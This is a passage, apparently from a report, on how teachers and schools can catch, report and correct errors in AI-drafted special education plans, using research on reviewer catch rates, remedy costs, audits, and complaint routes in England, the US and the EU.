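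Clinicians' handling of AI-drafted replies to patients varies just as much. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, and in more than half of those cases they kept no more than a tenth of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians using such drafts in practice nearly always had to edit them, and that the time savings were inconsistent. Heavy editing doesn't guarantee that clinicians catch most errors, because a clinician who rewrites a draft to sound like herself may still leave a wrong dose in it.

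But checking drafts can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because reviewers had to notice something that wasn't there. Owen's plan similarly left out the link with writing.

None of these studies reports how often reviewers catch errors in AI advice for special education, and neither do the experiments with ChatGPT and IEP goals, which measured quality. Any percentage a school gives for its own staff would therefore be a guess. Evidence from other work suggests that special education teachers will catch many errors they can spot by comparing two figures, but far fewer that require knowledge they don't have.

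### What the remedies would cost

Several changes could help reviewers catch more errors, and all of them take time. The table gives rough estimates for a teacher who prepares 20 AI-drafted plans a year. The minutes are assumptions that a school could replace with its own figures.

| Remedy | Assumed time | Time per year for 20 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the child's main needs before opening the draft | 5 minutes a plan | 1 hour 40 minutes |
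| Get an outline from the AI and write the text yourself | 20 minutes a plan | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Read the draft beside the child's records | 10 minutes a plan | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Test reviewers with planted errors | 10 practice drafts, 10 minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Have a second person read each plan | 15 minutes a plan | 5 hours |
| Audit one plan in ten | 30 minutes for each plan audited | 1 hour |
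| Look into warnings from an automated checker | 2 minutes a plan | 40 minutes |

Using all seven remedies would take 20 hours. On Mesquite's figures, the drafting tool might save a teacher with 20 pupils between 15 and 45 hours a year. If she saved only 15, the remedies would take more time than the AI saved. Most schools would have to choose which remedies to use.

### Judging first, or starting from an outline

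A reviewer who writes down what she expects before reading the draft can compare the two. Leila's class teacher, for example, might note that Leila gets lost in long instructions, retells stories well and tires when she writes. If the draft then opened with a storytelling goal, the teacher would immediately see that it looked wrong. Without the note, she might accept the goal as reasonable for a child with a language disorder.

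It is plausible that reviewers do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, but this is unproven. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered before they saw the advice, so the study can't show how they would have done if they had seen it first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did, so the trial gives no strong reason to prefer either order.

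Judging first also fails when the reviewer's own judgement is wrong. Owen's teacher would have written that he gets upset, and the chatbot's plan would have matched her note. Only the teaching assistant would have mentioned writing. If only one person has five minutes for this, it should be someone who has watched the child in the situation the plan covers.

The Georgetown students who tested two IEP generators proposed that such tools produce outlines instead of finished prose. Missing evidence can be easier to spot in an outline. Suppose Leila's outline lists retelling a five-event story as a goal but leaves the line for current evidence blank. Her teacher would probably ask why she needs that goal. In finished prose, a sentence about how Leila "continues to develop her narrative skills" could hide the gap.

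An outline contains no persuasive prose to sway the teacher who checks it. The teacher also has to write the final text herself, which makes her think about each line but uses up some of the time the AI saved. A little indirect evidence supports shorter output, since briefer chatbot answers helped adult learners notice faulty logic.

#### Pictures with the wrong number of cupcakes

An experiment with pictures shows what can go wrong after a teacher approves an outline. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) had 24 primary maths teachers illustrate word problems, such as one about three trays with two cupcakes on each. Every teacher used three tools for about 12 minutes each. The researchers then counted the objects in the pictures.

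| What the teacher could do | Pictures | Share with the right number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture and ask the AI for changes | 90 | 12.2% |
| Adjust a layout before the AI drew the picture | 117 | 59.8% |
| Move, copy or delete objects in the AI's draft | 93 | 97.9% |

With the second tool, teachers could check that the layout had three trays and six cupcakes before approving it. The AI then drew a new picture from the layout, and about 40% of these pictures had the wrong number of objects. A chatbot could also introduce errors when writing out an IEP from an outline the teacher had corrected, so she would have to check the finished version too, unless she wrote it herself.

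The timing of teachers' control explains at most part of the gap between 59.8% and 97.9%. The first two tools used an AI image generator, whereas the third placed ready-made drawings on the page according to a structured description. That method may have produced the right number of cupcakes more often even before a teacher edited the picture. Because the study compares three whole tools, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the teachers' control.

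Their comments still suggest why direct editing helps. Thirteen teachers said that changing one object in the third tool had predictable results, while seven said that the other tools altered parts they hadn't meant to change. A chatbot can also make unintended changes to text. If a teacher asks it to correct one goal and it returns the whole plan, she can't assume that the other goals are unchanged. Correcting the goal by hand is often quicker than rereading the whole plan.

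The more accurate tool didn't take longer either. In their 12 minutes, teachers made an average of 3.8 correct pictures with direct editing, 2.9 with the layout and 0.5 with descriptions alone. None of the pictures went to pupils, so the study didn't measure whether they helped anyone learn. A picture of cupcakes is also much easier to check than a plan for a child.

### Putting the evidence beside the draft

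The researchers who interviewed teachers in Punjab proposed showing the relevant standard beside the AI's output, and drafting software could show a child's records in the same way. For Owen, the software would show the line about the quiet corner beside eight notebook entries in which a written worksheet had just been handed out.

Two findings support showing reviewers the relevant record. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did better when they had information about the patient, and the people who checked emissions figures caught most of the errors they could find by using a table on the same screen. But the Greek teachers also had the evidence in front of them, with every answer marked right or wrong, and still left much of the error uncorrected. Displaying the record saves reviewers from having to search for it, but doesn't ensure that they use it.

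If the AI chooses which notes to show the reviewer, it may choose the ones that fit its recommendation, such as two entries saying that Owen was upset. The reviewer could then make the same mistake as the doctors who gave up a right answer because a source seemed to support a wrong one. It would be safer to show all the recent entries, or let the person who wrote them choose.

An AI's explanation can point a reviewer to something worth checking, but it is a poor substitute for checking the records. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

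In October 2025, Goulas and colleagues registered *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a planned experiment on whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. It will also measure workload, which matters because teachers may not keep using a remedy that doubles their reading.

### Testing the reviewers

A school can measure its catch rate by planting errors in practice drafts. Someone takes ten old plans, removes the names and adds two mistakes to each, such as a wrong score or a strategy that rewards a child for escaping a task. Staff review the plans as usual, without knowing how many errors there are. If a teacher finds 12 of the 20, her catch rate is 60%. With so few errors, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the result is better for seeing which kinds of error she misses than for ranking her against a colleague.

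The practice set should include sections without errors so that the school can count false alarms too. It should also stay separate from live plans, since a planted error that nobody found could become part of a child's legal entitlement. Beck and colleagues suggest placing such test items throughout a reviewer's work, but they haven't tested whether this makes people more careful.

Deciding what counts as an error is difficult, and the choice can change how helpful AI appears. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised people's accuracy on a set of medical images from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by the original labels. When the same answers were judged by an independent radiologist standard, with the ambiguous cases left out, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, about half the measured gain.

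Specialists can disagree more about plans for children than about many images. An occupational therapist may consider Leila's rest breaks essential, while a behaviour analyst may think they are the planted error. Two specialists should therefore agree on each error before anyone uses it in a test. This adds perhaps an hour or two of preparation, which several schools could share.

Practice at spotting errors may help teachers more than a general course on AI, because it shows them what they missed. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing training to help teachers recognise when their judgement is likely to be wrong. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes plans for a separate trial comparing grading with AI guidance and training, with AI but no training, and without AI. The trial should show whether training reduces errors, at least in grading.

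### A second reader, an audit or a program

A second reader seems likely to catch some of the errors the first one misses. If each catches 60% of errors, and an error missed by one is no more or less likely to be missed by the other, together they miss 16%. Of the ten errors in the earlier example, one or two would stay in use instead of four.

However, reviewers rarely miss errors purely by chance. For example, two people who have never met Leila will both accept the story goal. Beck and colleagues also cite research in which people's errors were more systematic when they worked from a machine's suggestions than when they worked alone. Agreement between two readers of the same AI draft may therefore be weak evidence of its quality. The second reader should know something the first doesn't, and should mark the draft before seeing the first reader's opinion.

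People reported fewer errors when they had to supply corrections, so Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them. They haven't tested the idea, but it would suit a school. A teaching assistant acting as second reader could put a question mark beside any line that doesn't sound like the child and leave the teacher to rewrite it. This would make it easier to object, but would probably also bring more false alarms.

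#### What a small audit can find

An audit takes less time because it covers only some of the plans. Suppose a district has 200 approved plans, four of which contain an error. An auditor who reads a random 20, at half an hour each, spends ten hours and has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the four. Reading 100 would take her 50 hours and raise that chance to 94%.

Small audits are much better at finding recurring faults than rare ones. If a tool sets an 80% success rate in nearly every goal, the pattern will be obvious in a sample of 20 plans, and the district can then search all 200 for the same wording. The sample has to include drafts that staff approved without changes, which the published search for errors in the LearnLM trial left out.

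#### Where a program can help

Automated checkers take almost no staff time until they raise a warning. A simple program can compare every score and date in a draft with the school's records. If Leila's file has a reading score of 84 and the draft has 48, the program will catch the difference even when a reviewer might be too tired to notice it. This check suits swapped digits, which Beck's participants still missed 18% of the time.

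It can't show whether the 84 was right in the first place, or whether Leila needs a reading goal. A second LLM could check the goal, but it may share the first model's assumptions about language disorders. It may also raise false alarms. Three per plan, at five minutes each to settle, would take a teacher with 20 plans five hours a year, far more than the 40 minutes in the table.

Even an accurate checking program could make human review worse if staff began to treat a draft without warnings as safe. Suppose five of the ten errors are wrong scores and dates, and the program catches all of them. If staff still catch 60% of the other five, which only a person could find, two errors remain. If they relax and catch only 20%, four remain, as many as before the school had the program.

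## Where does a report of an error go?

Some bad advice will get past every reviewer, and the person who notices may be someone nobody asked to check it. Owen, the nine-year-old in the earlier example, has a plan that gets him out of writing whenever he tears up a worksheet. His teaching assistant has counted more torn worksheets since the plan began, and she thinks the plan is making things worse.

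She or Owen's parents could tell several people, but most of them can act only on a particular kind of problem:

| Who hears about it | What they can act on | What they can change for Owen | Can they get the tool corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, SENCO or deputy head | Any concern about the plan | The plan itself, within days | No, but they can stop using it |
| DSL | A risk of harm | His immediate safety | No |
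| Supplier | A fault in the product | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Data protection regulator | Misused or inaccurate personal data | What his records say | Only in how it handles data |
| SEND tribunal | A council's decision on an EHC plan, or disability discrimination | His legal entitlement | No |
| US state education agency | A breach of IDEA | What the district must provide | No, but it can order the district to change its practice |
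| EU market surveillance authority | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Nothing directly | Yes |

These routes suit danger, misuse of data and missing support that a child should be getting. Owen's plan involves none of these. It is gentle and the school is carrying it out in full, but it is wrong for him. The school can write him a better plan, but only the supplier can readily change what the chatbot suggests to the next teacher, and nobody at the school has to tell the supplier about the error.

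### Inside the school

The teaching assistant will probably speak to Owen's teacher first, which makes sense because the teacher wrote the plan and can change it quickly. But the teaching assistant may not know that a chatbot drafted it, in which case she will report only that the plan isn't working. If the teacher rewrites the plan, Owen benefits, but the report goes no further and the chatbot could give a colleague the same advice.

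The teacher may also disagree, because on paper the plan is meeting its goal, and a teaching assistant may be reluctant to argue with the person who directs her work. In that case, it is better to report the error to the SENCO. She can compare the notebook with the plan, ask an educational psychologist to observe Owen, and check whether other pupils' plans use the same strategy. She can make that last check only if the school records which plans AI helped to write.

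If Owen's mother objects and nobody listens, she can use the complaints procedure that every English state school must have. A complaint can lead to an apology or a new plan. Senior staff and governors usually hear it, and they have little means of judging whether the software is at fault.

The DSL is the right person to tell if Owen might come to harm, for example if he starts hitting his head in the corner or an adult blocks his way out. The DSL can involve the council's social workers or the police. If he is sitting contentedly in the corner but missing an hour of lessons a week, the DSL will probably pass the matter back to the SENCO. Automated alerts won't help, because they come from pupils' own conversations with a chatbot, and Owen never typed anything.

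### What the supplier can do

The Department for Education expects suppliers of AI products for schools, whether for teachers or pupils, to have a formal complaints mechanism through which safety issues can be "escalated and resolved quickly". A supplier that accepts the teaching assistant's point could add a question to its behaviour tool about what happened just before each incident, which would benefit every school that uses the tool.

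But several things could stop the complaint. The standards don't define "safety issue", so a supplier could classify an ineffective strategy as a matter of teaching quality. They also expect suppliers to state what each product is for, including whether it is meant for pupils with SEND. If Owen's teacher used a general chatbot, the company can reply that it never offered the product for behaviour plans. It may also have no complaints process designed for teachers.

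The evidence needed to report an error may also be missing. The expectation that products log prompts and responses applies only to tools that pupils use. The tool that drafted Owen's plan could meet the standards without recording what his teacher typed, so the school has to save that text itself.

The supplier also has to reproduce the fault, which is difficult when the same description produces a different plan each time, as it did in the Georgetown tests. Suppose 30% of the plans for a boy like Owen let him escape the task. A supplier that generates three plans has about a one-in-three chance of missing the fault, and one that generates ten has about a 3% chance. A reply of "we could not replicate this" is therefore weak evidence unless the supplier says how many plans it generated.

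Suppliers sometimes act without reproducing a fault, as Google did when it switched off its shortcut to behaviour strategies. But the complaint in that case came from Common Sense Media, a national organisation that had press coverage and 100 plans to compare. A teaching assistant with one plan and a notebook has much less influence, although she has better evidence of what is wrong for Owen.

### Complaints about personal data

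If the teacher typed Owen's name and diagnosis into a consumer chatbot, his parents can complain to the school and then to the UK's data protection regulator. The regulator can investigate how the school and the company handled the information, but it won't assess whether a quiet corner was good advice for a boy who wants to avoid writing.

Data protection law is more useful when AI has invented a fact. If a plan wrongly says Owen is afraid of noise, his parents can ask the school to correct it, because the claim is personal data about him. The correction matters because later readers may think a professional observed the fear. American parents have a similar right under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. If the school refuses to amend the record, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add their own statement to the record.

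Neither right works well against bad advice, because a recommendation isn't a statement of fact that can be corrected. A parent can correct every false statement in the file, including "Owen is afraid of noise" if it is wrong, and still be left with the recommendation to "take Owen to a quiet corner".

### Disputes about support in England

The SEND tribunal hears appeals against councils' decisions on EHC plans, such as a refusal to assess a child or the provision in a final plan. Parents must normally appeal within two months of the decision, or within one month of the date of a mediation certificate if that is later. The tribunal can order a council to change the plan.

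Owen has only a behaviour plan that his school wrote, so his parents have no council decision to appeal. They could ask for an EHC assessment and appeal if the council refused, but that would be a very roundabout way to get rid of a quiet corner. They could also claim disability discrimination by the school, usually with a six-month deadline. They would have to show more than a poor choice of strategy, for example that the school failed to make a reasonable adjustment such as letting him dictate his answers.

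The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates how councils handle EHC plans, including delays and missing provision, but usually can't investigate what happens inside a school. If the quiet corner had been written into an EHC plan, the ombudsman could even criticise a council for failing to provide it. The parents would need to get the plan changed first.

### Disputes about support in the United States

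If Owen were an American pupil with an IEP, his parents would have more routes. Disability Rights Wisconsin (2023) tells parents they can ask for a meeting with the IEP team at any time. That is usually the quickest way to change a strategy, and Owen's parents could ask the school to bring the teaching assistant's notebook. If the meeting fails, they can try mediation, but only if the district agrees. Some states also offer informal help, such as Ohio, where a specialist explains the law and the options to parents before they file anything, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Dispute Resolution*.

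Any person or organisation, including the teaching assistant, can file a state complaint to have the state education agency investigate a breach of special education law. The agency normally has 60 days to decide and can order the district to put things right, for example by providing extra teaching to make up for what the child missed. A complaint can also cover many children at once. If a district had used one tool to write 200 similar plans, someone could complain that the plans were not individual, and the state could order the district to review them all. This is probably the strongest American route against a repeated AI error, although the order would bind the district and not the software company.

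In a due process hearing, the parents and the district present evidence to a hearing officer, who can order new assessments or services. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Special Education Effective Dispute Resolution* lists time limits of one year for a state complaint and two years for a due process hearing. Parents might miss even these deadlines, because they may need most of a school year to realise that a plan is failing, and longer to learn that AI had a part in it.

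Hearings are also slow, and a bad strategy can harm a child before the process ends. *Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Utah, describes a dispute over an autistic boy's support. His parents say that they asked for a functional behavioural assessment in January 2024, and that the district agreed to it but never carried it out. They requested a hearing that October, and the hearing officer ruled against them in March 2025. In May 2026, more than two years after they say they asked for the assessment, part of their appeal was still undecided.

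Many families still use these routes. ABC 17 News reports more than 54,000 requests for state dispute resolution in the 2022-23 school year. New York accounted for 68% of due process complaints nationally, according to K-12 Dive, so national totals are a poor guide to how easily a parent elsewhere can get a hearing. They also don't show how many disputes involved advice from AI. A parent can win without knowing that a chatbot wrote the plan, and the decision would then not mention the AI error.

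### Invented cases in Utah

The Wilkes dispute exposed AI errors in a legal document, not in the boy's plan. The parents' lawyers filed a 91-page complaint that cited nonexistent court decisions to support an argument about the two-year time limit. The district's lawyers noticed and told the court that the cases appeared to be AI hallucinations. Perry Zirkel, a special education law specialist, reported in NASET's journal that, after a separate hearing, the court ordered the parents' attorney to pay the district $7,000 for the legal expenses the invented cases had caused.

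Much the same happened in *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), in the US District Court for the District of Utah. The school district's lawyers found two invented cases and an invented quotation in the family's filings, and the judge imposed sanctions. Such errors are now common enough that the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of cases from around the world, according to Michigan Public (2025).

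In both Utah cases, the opposing lawyers had a reason to check every citation, and they could search a legal database to find out within minutes whether a case existed. Owen's plan has no opposing side, because his teacher, the deputy head and his parents all want it to work. There is also no database that lists the right strategy for him. The teaching assistant found the fault only because she was keeping count.

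### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU has created a route that leads from an incident to a correction of the tool, but it has a high threshold. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

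- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the company or the school becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days after a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or an incident involving critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that hides the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

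Owen's lost writing lessons would almost certainly not qualify, but a tool that systematically wrote harsher plans for pupils from one ethnic group might, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights.

The tool must also count as high-risk, and a behaviour adviser doesn't fit well into the Act's list of education uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on the company's intended purpose for it. A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person checks its output, so a company that sells software for assigning children to special schools can't avoid the reporting duty by pointing out that a head teacher approves each decision. But a company whose stated purpose is not on the list has no duty to report, even if its product does serious harm.

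Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make education systems high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, so companies will probably have little to report about school software before then. A system already on the market when the rules start can also stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly, but this exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities.

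The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for focusing on single events with a single cause, when harm can also build up over many occurrences. Its examples are trading systems and power grids, but the criticism also applies to schools. Owen's plan does a little damage each time he tears up a worksheet, without an incident on any one day.

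The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, which could reveal gradual harm, depending on what they measure. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, which includes testing a system's response time and its accuracy at specific tasks. A behaviour tool could do well on both tests while the pupils it advises on finish less and less work. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use it to encourage suppliers of school software to check what happened to the pupils.

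### Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases can show that an error in one place has also happened elsewhere. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its own incident reporting to fit with the OECD's monitor.

Both databases rely largely on published reports, especially news articles. A lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicidal teenager will therefore appear in them, but a goal that was too easy for Leila probably won't, because no journalist will write about it. Finding few special education cases in such a database would be very weak evidence that errors are rare.

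A database that accepted reports directly from schools would cover more errors. It would need to keep children anonymous, which takes more than leaving out names. A school could easily recognise "a nine-year-old with dyslexia who tears up worksheets" if the entry also named the town. An entry that gave the type of need, the tool, the advice and the result would be enough for most readers.

### What a useful report contains

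"The AI gave us a bad behaviour plan" gives the supplier nothing to investigate. A useful report lets someone who has never met Owen see what the tool received, what it produced and what happened next:

| What to record | Entry for Owen |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product name, the model shown on screen, and the date and time |
| Prompt | "Destroys his work and becomes upset", with a request for a plan |
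| Output | The full plan, exactly as the chatbot wrote it |
| Edits | None by the teacher or the deputy head |
| What adults did | Took him to the quiet corner all 14 times |
| Effect | Eight torn worksheets in the two weeks before, 14 in the two weeks after, about ten minutes of lessons missed each time |
| Suspected error | The plan removes him from writing, which is what he wants |

The date matters because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The prompt shows where the fault began. Owen's teacher didn't mention writing in hers, but if she had pasted in all eight notebook entries and the chatbot had still suggested the quiet corner, the tool would have a more serious fault.

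A record of edits prevents the school from blaming the software for a sentence the deputy head added. The account of what adults did also helps the school avoid misplaced blame. If staff had used the quiet corner only three times, the rise in torn worksheets would be weak evidence about the plan. The report should also mention anything else that changed in those weeks, such as harder writing tasks.

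Most of this takes a few minutes if the teacher saved the prompt and output when she made the plan, but may be impossible two months later if she didn't. The teacher who deletes her meeting recordings at the end of each day protects families' privacy, but she also deletes the evidence of anything the AI misheard. A school could keep the prompt and output in the child's file, where it already stores sensitive records, and send the supplier a copy without the child's name, school or other identifying details.

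The school should also ask the supplier whether it reproduced the fault, in how many attempts, what it changed and whether it told other schools. Otherwise the teaching assistant may receive only an acknowledgement and never learn whether anyone read her notebook.

### Withdrawing text that people have copied

Correcting the tool does not correct the plans it has already written. By the time the SENCO agrees that Owen's plan is wrong, the deputy head may have emailed it to six members of staff, someone may have printed it for the supply teachers' folder, and his mother may have it on the fridge. The teacher may also have pasted a paragraph into a report for the educational psychologist. If the SENCO replaces only the file on the shared drive, a supply teacher could still follow the printed plan and take Owen to the quiet corner.

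The simplest precaution is to put a date and version number on every plan and list who has a copy. The SENCO can then send everyone on the list the new version and say plainly what has changed: "Do not take Owen away from his writing when he tears the sheet. Help him do two sentences first." Staff need the new instruction when the old one is withdrawn, or they will have no plan the next time he tears up a sheet.

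The school should keep the old version, marked as withdrawn, because parents may need it for a complaint and the supplier may need it to find the fault. But any software that drafts new plans from existing records should not have access to it. Otherwise, next year's tool could find the statement that Owen "responds well to a quiet corner" and recommend a quiet corner again, and his file would appear to support the advice.

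Correcting an error in some documents requires a formal change. In the United States, a teacher can't delete a strategy from an IEP alone. The team has to meet, or the parents and the district have to agree to the amendment in writing. In England, the council has to make any change to an EHC plan. Staff should start the process at once, since the faulty provision remains legally binding until the process ends.

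Finding other children with the same problem is harder. The SENCO can search the school's plans for a distinctive phrase such as "until he has settled", but an LLM may have worded the same idea differently for another child. A list of every plan the tool helped to write would be more reliable, if the school has one. She would then have to read each plan with someone who knows the child, because a strategy that was wrong for one pupil may suit another.
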